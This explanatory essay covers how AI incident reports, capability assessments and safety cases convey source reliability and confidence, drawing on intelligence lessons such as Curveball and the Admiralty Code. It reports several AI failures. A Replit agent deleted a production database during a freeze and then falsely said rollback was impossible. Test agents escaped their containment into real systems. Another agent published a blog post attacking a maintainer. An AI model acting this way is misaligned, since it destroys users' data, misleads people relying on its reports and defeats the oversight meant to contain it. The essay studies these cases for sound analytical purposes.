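# Communicating source reliability and confidence in AI incident and capability reports

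## Three kinds of AI report and what a reader needs to know about their claims

Much of the public evidence about how AI systems behave comes in three kinds of document. Incident databases collect accounts of harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. Capability assessments describe what a model did or failed to do in tests. Safety cases argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. All three contain claims that most readers cannot check, because the evidence is in a company's server logs, an unreleased model or one witness's memory. Communicating source reliability and confidence means telling these readers where a claim came from, how far to trust whoever made it, how likely it is to be true and how well supported that judgement is. Intelligence services have standard methods for this, but AI reports differ widely in how they do it, and some barely attempt it.

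### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a venture investor and founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent about a hundred hours building an application on Replit, a platform where users describe a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. He posted about the project on X as he worked. On 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted the project's production database, which held its live records, during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing.

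SaaStr later reported losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and said the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent could reach the real records during development work because testing and live use shared one database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on 20 July. NDTV reproduced the opening of the post, in which Masad wrote that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible". Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to determine what had happened. Replit, the party with the most to lose from the story, thus confirmed the deletion. Masad did not confirm everything Lemkin had posted, and the promise of a postmortem suggests that Replit did not yet know the full sequence of events either.

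Part of the agent's own account was false. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin's screenshots show the agent admitting that it ran a database command without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. It also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that no automatic backups existed, which he believed for a time. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked after all. He later told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's word.

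Parts of the story remained uncertain. Lemkin said the data were real but the application was a demo. The Stack noted that he had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and suggested that the word "production" somewhat overstated the status of a quickly built pet project.

### Six questions about one claim

A reader who reads "an AI agent deleted a company's live database" can ask who first said so, how that person knew, how many others knew independently, what exactly the claim is, how likely it is to be true, and how firm that judgement of likelihood is. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to another.

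Who made a claim and how they knew it together give the claim's *provenance*, the path it took from the person, log or test that first produced it to the text the reader sees. Lemkin was the first to say both that he had ordered a freeze and that the agent had panicked. He knew about the freeze because he had typed the orders. His only evidence of the panic was the agent's text, and a language model's explanation of its own action is more generated text, which may not match what caused the action. Even the number of lost records may come from the agent's text, since Tom's Hardware reported it as part of the agent's admission.

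A reader who knows where a claim came from still needs to judge *source reliability*, which is how far the source can be trusted on that kind of claim, given its record, access and interest. Masad had access to Replit's systems and an interest in playing the matter down, so an admission from him counts for more than a denial would have. The agent had the closest access of anyone because it ran the command, but it was still wrong about the backups. SaaStr says this was because the agent could not consult Replit's internal documentation on them.

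*Information credibility* is how believable a single claim is, given its fit with other evidence and any independent confirmation. The agent was a poor source, but it correctly said that it had deleted the data, and Masad confirmed this. A reader who rejected everything from a poor source would have rejected the central fact of the case. This is why the Admiralty Code, the NATO grading system, rates the source (A to F) separately from the information (1 to 6).

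A reader also needs to know how many *independent origins* a claim has, meaning first-hand sources that did not learn it from one another. Several reports may share one origin. The AI Incident Database attaches five news reports to *Incident 1152*, but the deletion has at most two independent origins, Lemkin and Replit. The Economic Times and Cybernews both open by attributing the story to Lemkin, and The Register was still waiting for a comment from Replit when it published. Masad's post begins by saying that the company had seen Lemkin's, so Replit counts as a second origin only to the extent that its staff then looked at their own systems.

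A report can misstate a claim even when its sources are reliable. Masad wrote that data was deleted, but the NDTV story that quotes him opens with the deletion of "an entire code base", which would mean the program itself. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives "permanent data loss" among its reasons for classing the event as an incident. Lemkin got the data back. His testimony and Masad's are good evidence that data was deleted, but they provide no evidence that the loss was permanent.

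*Likelihood* is the probability that a claim is true or that an event will happen, so it depends on exactly what is claimed. It is close to certain that Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data. Whether another agent in the same position would do so is a separate question, which Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* by rebuilding the situation offline. An agent had to fix a bug in a demo application during a code freeze, in a repository whose tests ran against the production database. A matched control differed only in that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is evidence that sharing the database can cause such a loss. The researchers note that their method cannot draw on the company's logs, so it does not establish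 why Replit's agent acted as it did in July 2025.

*Confidence* is how well supported a judgement is, and so how much new evidence would be likely to move it. Suppose a careful reader on 19 July, with only Lemkin's posts and screenshots to go on, thought the deletion 90 per cent likely. After Masad's reply, the reader might say 99 per cent. The likelihood has risen by only nine points, but the judgement is now much harder to shift. On 19 July a denial from Replit, backed by logs, could have brought the reader down to even odds, but two days later hardly any new evidence could have done so. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes some consensus among risk researchers that a probability should come with a judgement of the strength of the knowledge behind it. It also finds that a proposed format for AI impact cards, which are short public summaries of a system's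 risks, has room for likelihood and severity but little on the uncertainty in either.

A *verbal probability* is a word or phrase, such as "likely", used in place of a numerical probability. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. The word "reportedly", which appears three times in the short description of Incident 1152, attributes the claim to somebody else without indicating how likely it is, although readers may well mistake it for a verbal probability.

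A *mark* is any short standard label attached to a claim to describe its source, its likelihood or the support for it. An Admiralty grade is a mark, and so is "likely" when the writer has defined the probability range it stands for.

### Who writes the reports and who relies on them

Human editors compile the AI Incident Database from public sources. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) separates the *incident record*, the database's own summary of one event, from the reports attached to it, which are source documents such as news stories or court filings. The database collects publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm and does not adjudicate each of them, partly because editors seldom have more than incomplete third-party accounts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues,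 2024) concludes that uncertainty about cause, severity and technical detail is unavoidable in this work. The database is growing fast. Paeth and colleagues counted a little over 750 incidents in 2024, and the records that editors added between May and July 2026 are numbered 1471 to 1618.

The AI Incident Database lists its users as system architects, product developers, public relations managers, researchers, policy researchers and the general public. An engineer might check it for similar incidents before giving an agent write access to a database. A legislator might look there for evidence that a kind of harm is common, which is riskier because its records cover only what somebody made public.

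The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. When an event enters the monitor, a model writes its title, summary and other details from three articles. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the information. The monitor is meant to inform policy discussions, but because a model writes each summary only once, in the first days, an early mistake such as "permanent" can stay in the file after the facts have come out.

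Some entries in incident collections do not describe actual harm. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a demonstrated capability, because nobody had documented harm to a customer, but classifies the Replit deletion as realised harm. A reader who counts both as "incidents" loses the distinction between harm that occurred and harm that was shown to be possible.

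A *capability assessment* makes claims of the second sort, using tests to describe what an AI model can or cannot do. The best-known form is the system card, which a developer writes and publishes with a new model. Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, write other assessments. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Customers use them to decide what to trust the model with, and officials use them to judge whether the model is a cause for concern. The developer is an interested source when it writes the assessment, because it is evaluating its own product.

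A test result also depends on *elicitation*, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance. A model that fails a task with a careless prompt and no tools may pass it with a better prompt and a few hours of an engineer's time, so "the model cannot do this" is always partly a claim about how hard the testers tried. The result depends, too, on what the testers thought to test. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry's 487 records with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 cases in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Ninety-two of the registry's records are failures that involved no attacker. An agent could therefore pass the whole suite and still delete a database without being attacked, as Replit's agent did.

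A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its conclusion is called the *top-level claim*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and lists aerospace, cars and healthcare among the fields that adopted them later. Typically the organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or senior manager reads it to decide whether the system may operate. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made safety cases part of their safety frameworks, their policies for handling dangerous capabilities.

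Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases use the name but leave out much of the method. In established practice, the argument begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Many AI safety cases begin after training and rest on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with tests as one step among many. This matters to readers because two documents with the same title and much the same top-level claim may rest on quite different amounts of evidence.

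Readers may also not fully understand a safety case. Writing one is only feasible with simplified models of the system, and whoever signs it off may not see where the simplifications affect its conclusions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines whether a safety case could make the decision makers' understanding explicit and open to assessment.

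### The comparison with intelligence work

Intelligence analysts have long had to write about things their readers cannot check, using sources with reasons to distort the truth, for officials who must decide before the facts are known. AI reports share these conditions to some degree. For example, a company using Replit's agent on its own data on the weekend of 19 July 2025 had to decide whether to disconnect it, and its main evidence was a stranger's posts.

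Two directives for American intelligence analysts are relevant here. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) outlines Intelligence Community Directive 206, under which analysts describe a source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise. Directive 203 requires them to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and to base their confidence partly on the quantity and quality of the source material, as *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) explains. Both papers discuss AI tools that analysts might use, so applying the directives to reports about AI is a further step. Following Directive 206, an analyst might describe Lemkin as a paying user of the platform who knew first-hand what instructions he gave and what appeared on his screen, but had no access to Replit's logs. The analyst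 might add that he had lost a hundred hours of work and had a large audience, either of which could have affected his account.

The comparison with intelligence reports is weaker when a claim's source is public. An intelligence analyst often cannot name a source without endangering someone, so a grade has to stand in for evidence that the reader will never see. Lemkin's posts were public, so an incident database can link to them, and a grade can save the reader time without having to replace the source. Some AI claims can also be tested long afterwards, unlike most claims about a foreign government. Wang and colleagues built their replications at an average cost of $3.28 each. Capability assessments and safety cases are more like intelligence reports, because a developer may withhold test questions or details that would help someone misuse the model.

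Readers differ too. Officials who receive intelligence reports tend to see the same scales week after week, some have been trained in them, and they can often ask the analyst questions. The AI Incident Database serves everyone from system architects to the general public, and most of them have never opened the editors' guide, which explains when to write "reportedly".

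## Provenance: where a claim began and how many independent origins it has

The word "reportedly" leaves open who made a claim first, and whether the others who repeat it had any way of knowing.

A claim's provenance is the *chain* of people, documents and programs that carried it from its *origin* to the reader. The claim can lose a qualification or pick up an error at every link. Two sources are not independent if one learned the claim from the other, even indirectly. Readers tend to count the reports at the end of the chain, as they might with the news stories about Replit, because those are the ones they can see. *Circular reporting* is especially misleading because a claim from one origin comes back by a different route and readers take it for confirmation.

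### What a second report adds

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4 in favour, before hearing any report of it. A source then reports the claim. If the source would do so in 80 per cent of the cases where the claim is true and 20 per cent of the cases where it is false, the report is four times as likely when the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the reader should multiply the odds by 4, which gives 4 to 4, or a 50 per cent chance.

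A second source with the same record, who found out separately, multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. But if the second source merely repeated the first, the repetition would have appeared whether the claim was true or false, so the odds don't change and the reader should stay at 50 per cent. The same is true of a hundred repetitions. A reader who mistook them for separate findings would calculate odds with about sixty digits.

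Usually the reader doesn't know whether the second source copied the first. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it did. Given the first report, the second then appears in 84 per cent of cases where the claim is true (the 20 per cent where it copies, plus 80 per cent of the rest) and in 36 per cent of cases where it is false. Dividing 84 by 36 gives a multiplier of about 2.3, which brings the reader's confidence to 70 per cent, instead of the 80 per cent that an independent second report would give. The 20 per cent chance of copying therefore removes a third of the increase from the second report. With an even chance of copying, the reader's confidence is 60 per cent.

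Sources can be dependent even if neither copied the other. Two investigators who have never met will make the same mistake if they both trust the same forged letter. Multiplying by 4 a second time is correct only if, when the claim is false, an error by one source doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

What the second source confirms also matters. If a man says he saw soldiers loading weapons at a depot, and a satellite picture shows the depot where he said it was, the picture is good evidence that he knows the depot but very little evidence that soldiers were loading weapons there.

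### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint written judgement, that Iraq had biological weapons. They did so largely because they believed Iraq had mobile plants for making them. After the 2003 invasion the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found no stockpiles and no mobile plants. In *Case Study: Iraq* (2005) the Silberman–Robb Commission, which the US president had appointed to explain the failure, traced the belief in the plants almost entirely to one man.

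Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which sent analysts almost 100 reports of his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service would not give the Americans direct access to him. The Defense Department's collectors regarded themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether he was believable. But from the reports, analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and it was. Checking whether he had been where he said was the collectors' job, and they did not try. When investigators checked in 2003 and 2004, they learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the programme he described began. Travel records placed him outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed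 to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers.

The agencies attributed the judgement on mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". That was literally true. Besides Curveball there were three other people, each with one report:

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of the reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA judged it fabricated and recalled it in May 2004 |
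| Another asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | He contradicted it in October 2003; nobody recalled it |
| A man whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, brought forward | One, in early 2002 | The Defense Department declared him a fabricator in May 2002, five months before the estimate |
| A further source, whose details remain classified | One | The Commission called this source problematic too |

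By the time the estimate was issued, the agencies had already discredited one of the three corroborating witnesses. An aide to the CIA's deputy director later said that without Curveball the judgement rested on one other human source, "but not much more".

Some of the other corroboration was like that in the depot example. At a meeting in December 2002, a CIA weapons analyst defended Curveball's reporting as detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source. An officer from the CIA's operations side answered that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the site, and that he could have found some of the rest in public sources, but the analyst prevailed.

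The Commission found that analysts gave Curveball's account undue weight because it fitted what they already believed about Iraq. In Bayesian terms, they used their prior twice, once as the starting odds and again as a reason to multiply those odds by a larger number. They also explained away facts that did not fit. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path Curveball's trucks were supposed to use. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. But if a wall counts as evidence of concealment, a clear path has to count as evidence against it, and nobody was going to read a clear path that way.

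After the invasion, coalition forces captured two trailers, which the CIA presented in May 2003 as probable mobile plants and as evidence that Iraq had been hiding a weapons programme. Curveball looked at photographs of the trailers and picked out components that he said resembled those he had described. To that extent, the physical evidence for his story depended on his own word. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been for making hydrogen.

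Britain also relied heavily on a few sources. Two main sources produced more than 80 per cent of the human intelligence reports that materially influenced British assessments of Iraqi deception, and one of the two produced two-thirds of the reports. These figures come from the 2004 Butler Review of British intelligence, as cited by the Iraq Inquiry, a later British inquiry into the war.

### The Niger documents

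Readers mistook the many reports from one man, Curveball, for reports from many sources. In the uranium story, the same set of papers reached the CIA by two routes.

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. One included the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. The reports fitted earlier information that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had planned a visit to Niger in 1999. This made them easier to believe, but a forger who knew about the visit would naturally have built on it.

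In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about a reported uranium deal with Iraq. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no contract, but that an Iraqi delegation had met him in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium sales. Analysts interpreted Wilson's findings according to what they already thought. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in its *Niger Conclusions* (2004) that the trip made the original reports more credible to most analysts, while State Department analysts thought it supported their view that Niger was unlikely to sell.

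The documents surfaced on 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave them to the US embassy in Rome. The embassy's copies went to the State Department and to parts of the CIA, which did not keep them. The CIA's weapons analysts obtained copies only months later. When the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, examined the papers, it concluded at once that they were forgeries. The signatures were false, officials had the wrong titles, and one document referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The agency's head reported this to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* the CIA agreed four days later. The CIA then worked out that its three original reports were based on the same forged papers, so the foreign service's reports and the journalist's documents had a single origin.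 It recalled those three reports in April.

The Senate committee thought it reasonable for analysts to assess, until October 2002, that Iraq might have been seeking uranium from Africa. It objected to the agencies' stronger wording in the estimate, that Iraq "began vigorously trying to procure" uranium. It also criticised the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency for not examining the papers carefully after a State Department analyst had warned them.

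People still dispute whether the claim had a separate British origin. The British government had published its own claim about African uranium in September 2002, and President Bush cited it in January 2003 with the words "the British government has learned". The phrase usefully names the source, but "learned" also implies that the claim is true. The Butler Review defended the British judgement. Its text, excerpted in Fox News' *Raw Data*, refers to intelligence from "several different sources" about the purpose of the 1999 visit, and argues that the forgery does not undermine the British assessment because the British did not have the forged documents when they made it.

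The last step of that argument is weaker than it looks, because the CIA had not seen the documents in September 2002 either, yet its reports still came from them. To show independence, Butler's committee needed to know where the British sources had got their information, not just what the British had on file. The committee did read the British intelligence and judged the claim well founded. But the CIA said in a memorandum of June 2003 that it no longer believed there was enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad, and Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, accused the Butler Report of leaving out details that would have undermined its account. A reader who cannot see the British reports has to treat them as possibly dependent, which in the earlier arithmetic gives a figure between 50 and 80 per cent.

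### How the warnings fell away

In December 2000 an American report on Iraq's biological weapons relied on "credible reporting from a single source", and its writers added that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced agents. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three of them. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. The following month's estimate stated flatly, with high confidence, that Iraq "has" biological weapons. Over those two years the wording had strengthened much more than the evidence, which had grown by some further reports from Curveball and the three single reports in the table.

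Doubts about Curveball existed throughout, but they were softened as they reached more senior officials. A Defense Department official on loan to the CIA met him in May 2000 and was worried by his apparent hangover and his excellent English, since the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. Operations supervisors received these concerns in writing on 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. The CIA division chief who dealt with the foreign service said that its representative had warned over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. That December, an aide's memorandum for the CIA's deputy director reported that the intelligence agencies had judged the source credible "after an exhaustive review". Further down, the memorandum reduced the doubts to a remark that the foreign service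 might be downgrading its evaluation.

The Commission concluded that the criticism grew milder as people wrote it down and passed it up the ranks, and found no sign that it reached Powell. The people who depended on the source had not heard the doubts in full. The division chief remembered warning the deputy director, John McLaughlin, and mentioning the problem to Tenet the night before the speech, but neither man remembered this. The division chief also told the Commission that he had at first thought the lunch conversation "no big deal" because he assumed there were other streams of reporting. Like others who doubted the source, he did not know how much depended on that one person.

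A filing problem did similar damage in the case of the Iraqi National Congress source. When the Defense Department declared him a fabricator in May 2002, it issued a notice but did not attach it to his report, which stayed in circulation. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, which was not always obvious from the text. By July they were using the report again, and it went into the estimate and Powell's speech. A Defense Department official who knew about the notice attended the meetings that vetted the speech, but did not realise that the information under discussion came from that source.

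In Britain, caveats were lost when secret assessments became a public document. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for British ministers, had repeatedly warned that its intelligence on Iraq was limited. The government published a dossier based on the committee's work in September 2002, but left out those warnings. Lord Butler called the omission a "serious weakness" in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). Some of the judgements had begun as cautious assumptions for military planners, who need to prepare for the worst. According to passages from Butler quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the dossier's drafters shortened these judgements and dropped the caveats. Defence intelligence specialists had wanted the dossier to say "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge" when it claimed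 that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes, but they did not get the change.

Long reporting chains also contributed. In September 2002 SIS, the British foreign intelligence service, issued two reports to a very small circle that excluded the specialist analysts best able to test new intelligence on chemical weapons. SIS withdrew both in July 2003. By then it had interviewed the person supposedly at the far end of the chain, who, according to the Iraq Inquiry, denied ever having produced the information.

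The inquiries disagreed about uranium but agreed about motive. The American commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements, and Butler found no deliberate distortion. Sir Richard Dearlove, head of SIS at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry, in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, that the dossier matched what the service then believed. If that is right, warnings can disappear from a text without anybody wanting to mislead, because each person in the chain shortens it a little and assumes that the next reader can ask.

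### The sourcing rules that followed

Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires American intelligence analysts to describe each source, and also covers chains of sources and the body of sources as a whole. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the first version in October 2007 and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the current one in January 2015. Analysts must include a numbered citation wherever a judgement depends on a source, and should cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form. An analyst who reads about a technical report in a news story should therefore find the report and cite it. If a source is likely to vanish, such as a chat transcript or a phone call, analysts must keep a record of it for at least a year.

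The rule that bears most directly on Curveball is the "source summary statement", a short account of all the sourcing behind a document. Analysts should use it to describe the sources' strengths and weaknesses, say which sources matter most to the key judgements, and identify which ones meaningfully corroborate or conflict with one another. For the mobile plants, the statement might have read: *This judgement rests mainly on one Iraqi engineer, whom a foreign service questioned and whom we have not been able to vet. Two other people have each provided a single report. We have withdrawn a report from a third person.* A senior official who read that would have known to ask about the engineer. Britain adopted something similar after the Butler Report, adding a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence to the front page of each Joint Intelligence Committee assessment.

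ODNI strongly encourages the summary statement but does not require it, and Directive 206 has agencies remove the sourcing information before they release an analysis to the public. Protecting sources is a good reason to remove it, but this gives the least help to readers who can't ask questions, as the readers of the British dossier could not. AI incident reports are nearly always public, so their writers can borrow the summary statement but have to keep the sourcing information in the published version.

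In December 2024, ODNI extended its rules with a standard for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the standard also covers services that use AI.

### Source laundering in AI incidents

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) applies a provenance test to some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. In each, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests reached real systems. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A misconfigured environment gave Anthropic's models live internet access, and some of them compromised real services. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations through a connection the testers had not intended.

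Raftari worried about *source laundering*. A chatbot's answer may place a publisher's name beside a paragraph without showing which sentence the publisher supports, and readers mistake the nearness for verification. An unsupported sentence thereby acquires a respectable origin that it never had. To prevent this, Raftari sorted every material claim into one of three levels:

- **Level A** is primary evidence that a reader can attribute to a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body.
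- **Level B** is reputable secondary reporting that clearly attributes the claim.
- **Level C** is unverified synthesis or inference, including anything that appears only in an AI-generated answer. A Level C claim may prompt a question but cannot establish a fact.

Raftari then applied the scheme to an AI-generated search answer about the OpenAI incident. The answer got the outline right, including the unintended internet access and the compromise of Hugging Face. But it said the agents had "escaped virtual containment", which merges several distinct failures, and had "acted independently", which hides the role of shared infrastructure and repeated test runs. It also gave exact totals and named statutes without a source for each. This example is a single answer checked by one researcher, so it doesn't show how common such problems are.

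The three levels record how close the evidence is to the event, but not how many independent origins it has. Reuters and The Guardian both reported that Gemini had stopped in all three instances, and both were reporting what Google had told journalists. A reader can therefore be very sure that Google said it. But the two reports have only one origin for the claim that Gemini did stop, and that is Google, whose model was at fault. For the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account from its own side, which comes much closer to two origins.

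First-hand evidence can also be incomplete, even when it comes from the best available source. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after a review that covered 141,006 test sessions. That disclosure would count as Level A. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident, which it had missed because the review left out some sessions.

### When the retelling changes the claim

Sometimes the original account is wrong. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying its targets. The society published the story in its conference summary, and news outlets around the world repeated it. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton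 then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, which the Air Force had never run. Many of the outlets had accurately quoted a named officer in a relevant position. Asking for the test's date, location or written record would have been a better check than finding another outlet with the same quotation.

A retelling can also make a claim appear to have an origin it does not have. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, turned down a code change from an account that he identified as an AI agent. The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026), who drew on Shambaugh's own account. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the episode in an article that attributed to Shambaugh quotations an AI tool had made up. In its *Editor's Note* (2026),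 Ars Technica called this "a serious failure of our standards", and it withdrew the article. The AI Incident Database recorded the false quotations separately and linked that record to the one on the agent's post.

Readers normally take a direct quotation to mean that a journalist obtained the source's words, often by speaking to the source. Someone who read Shambaugh's blog and then the Ars Technica article could reasonably have thought that a reporter had checked with him. Because the quotations were invented, the article added no more evidence than a copy of the blog would have, but it looked like a fresh interview. Comparing the wording of the two would not have exposed the invention, since a real interview would also have produced new wording.

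There is experimental evidence that language models drop qualifications when they summarise research. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten models summarise scientific abstracts and articles, and compared 4,900 of the summaries with the originals. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the research supported, such as "the treatment is effective" where the original had "the treatment was effective in this sample". The worst models overgeneralised in this way in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as summaries of the same articles by human experts. Models told to avoid inaccuracies overgeneralised more.

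The change from "was" to "is" in those summaries resembles the change from "suggests" to "has" in the American assessments of Iraq. Developers have since replaced the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, so the percentages may not hold for current models. Anyone can check a current summary by comparing its verbs, sample and conditions with those in the original.

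## Rating the source and rating the information

A reader who has checked a summary against its original still has to decide whether to believe the original, which depends on who made the claim and how well it fits what else the reader knows. The Admiralty Code rates these separately, with a letter for the source and a number for the information. According to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War. NATO later adopted it, and analysts who track computer attacks now use it too.

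### The letters and the numbers

The first person to handle a report assigns it a code and passes both to an analyst who may never meet the source. The letter in the code records how much the grader doubts the source's authenticity, trustworthiness or competence. The definitions below are shortened from Icard (2024), *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*.

| Letter | Label | Definition |
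|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt; a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubt, but valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt, but valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | Lacks all three qualities; a history of invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the source |

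The number records how well the claim fits other information.

| Number | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Other independent sources confirm it; consistent with other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed; consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed; agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed; possible; no other information on the subject |
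| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the information |

NATO requires graders to consider the source and the information "independently of each other", so any letter can go with any number. An A1 report comes from a source with a perfect record, and independent sources confirm it. An A5 report comes from an equally good source but contradicts what else is known, so the analyst should look for an explanation, such as a faulty instrument, before discarding either the source or the other evidence. An E1 report comes from a source with a bad record, but independent sources confirm it. The Replit agent's admission that it had deleted the data came close to E1 once Masad had confirmed it. F6 means that the grader has no basis for judging either the source or the claim, so the worst grade is E5, even though F and 6 come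 last in their tables.

The rule keeps readers from counting the source's record twice. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on a claim, the source's good record multiplies the odds by 4, and unrelated evidence multiplies them by 2. The odds should end at 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If the grader has already let the source's record improve the number, the number reflects both factors, and a reader who multiplies by 4 again for the letter arrives at 32 to 1, or 97 per cent.

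The definitions can be hard to apply. A claim on which there is "no other information" gets a 4, but a claim that the grader has "no basis" for evaluating gets a 6, and a report of a new kind of AI failure could fit either. A claim is graded 2, "probably true", merely because it is consistent with other information, as Curveball's story was with what analysts already believed. A grade of 1 requires independent confirmation, but *Quantitative Information Evaluation*, a book chapter on modelling the two ratings, criticises the doctrine for largely neglecting relations between sources that report the same thing. A hurried grader could give a 1 to the claim that Gemini had stopped in all three intrusions because Reuters and The Guardian both carried it, even though both got it from Google.

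### How army officers graded reports

In the 1960s Baker, McKendry and Mace collected every message that two US Army divisions filed during seven days of a field exercise, to study spot reports, which are short messages about what a unit has just seen. According to Icard, 695 reports had both grades, and in 608 of them (87 per cent) the letter and number had the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on). Of those 608, 518 were graded B2. The officers never used 21 of the 36 possible codes.

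When the two grades differed, the source got the better one 75 times and the information only 12 times. The officers could imagine doubtful information from a good source, but hardly ever sound information from a poor one.

Matching grades can be correct, because reliable sources mostly report true things. The exercise also gave the officers little reason to use the other codes. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969), in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*, note that spot reports nearly always came from troops in contact with the enemy or from long-range patrols, and that exercise scenarios rarely included deceitful messages. B2 may well have been the right grade for many reports from the army's own patrols. The figures show that readers learned very little from the code in that exercise, but they are weaker evidence that graders cannot separate the two judgements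 when sources differ in reliability.

Officers also left the grades out if they had to write a report on plain paper instead of the standard form. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors on about 15 per cent of the letter grades and 49 per cent of the number grades. The number is probably harder because the grader has to know what else has been reported on the subject. A flow chart of yes-or-no questions did not make graders faster or more accurate. Ringel and colleagues concluded that intelligence staff did not have time for the scheme, and suggested that a direct estimate of probability might replace it.

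### How readers interpreted the codes

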